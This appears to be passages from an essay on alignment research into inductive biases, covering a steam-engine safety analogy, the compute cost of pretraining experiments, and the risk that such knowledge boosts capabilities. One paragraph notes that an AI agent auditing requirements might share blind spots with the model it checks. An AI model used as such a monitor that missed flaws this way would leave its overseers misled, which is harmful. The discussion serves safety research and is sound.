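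The comparison illustrates well how a technology can advance faster than the science behind it. It is a weaker argument for theory, because the committee's practical remedies did not depend on thermodynamics. Someone could reasonably conclude from the same history that safety money should go to better valves first. Hoogland would answer that the engines kept changing, and that rules of thumb learned at one pressure are not safe at another. That answer is more persuasive for AI, because the systems change within months.

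### What it costs

*Evidence Sets* acknowledged that research on inductive biases gives little help in choosing the right objective. The requirements in *Alignment via Generalization* have the same weakness, since somebody has to choose them and decide how much each one counts.

The work is also hard to automate because deciding which findings to believe takes judgement. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write requirements and search for missing ones, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model it was checking. AI systems that read the literature on inductive biases might have a similar problem, especially if they have those biases themselves.

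Experiments quickly become expensive because researchers have to train whole models, usually several times. Sinha and colleagues compared seven kinds of pretraining and trained three models of each kind, using 64 graphics processors for up to three days per model, or up to about 97,000 processor-hours in total. Their models were about 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3. Few people outside the largest companies could repeat such a comparison on a current model. The Alignment Project offered its grantees more computing power than universities can usually afford, but still far less than developers use for their leading systems. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, which helps explain why researchers have studied it in most recent experiments on language models.

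The last drawback is that knowledge of inductive biases can also make AI more capable. Hoogland says that "alignment techniques are capability techniques". Silverstein and Ganguli will test whether a change to the transformer makes training more predictable, and also whether it makes their optimiser faster and improves performance. A developer who knew how to choose training data that makes a model honest could probably use the same knowledge to choose data that makes it better at programming or persuasion.

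The risk of advancing AI capabilities depends on the research. Inoculation prompting mainly stops a model from learning a trait that developers don't want, so it adds little capability. A better optimiser would speed up every kind of training, including training by developers who don't care about safety. Companies would have a commercial reason to adopt an optimiser that improves performance, which is an advantage. But if they used it to train more powerful models sooner, safety researchers would have less time to check whether their predictions still held.
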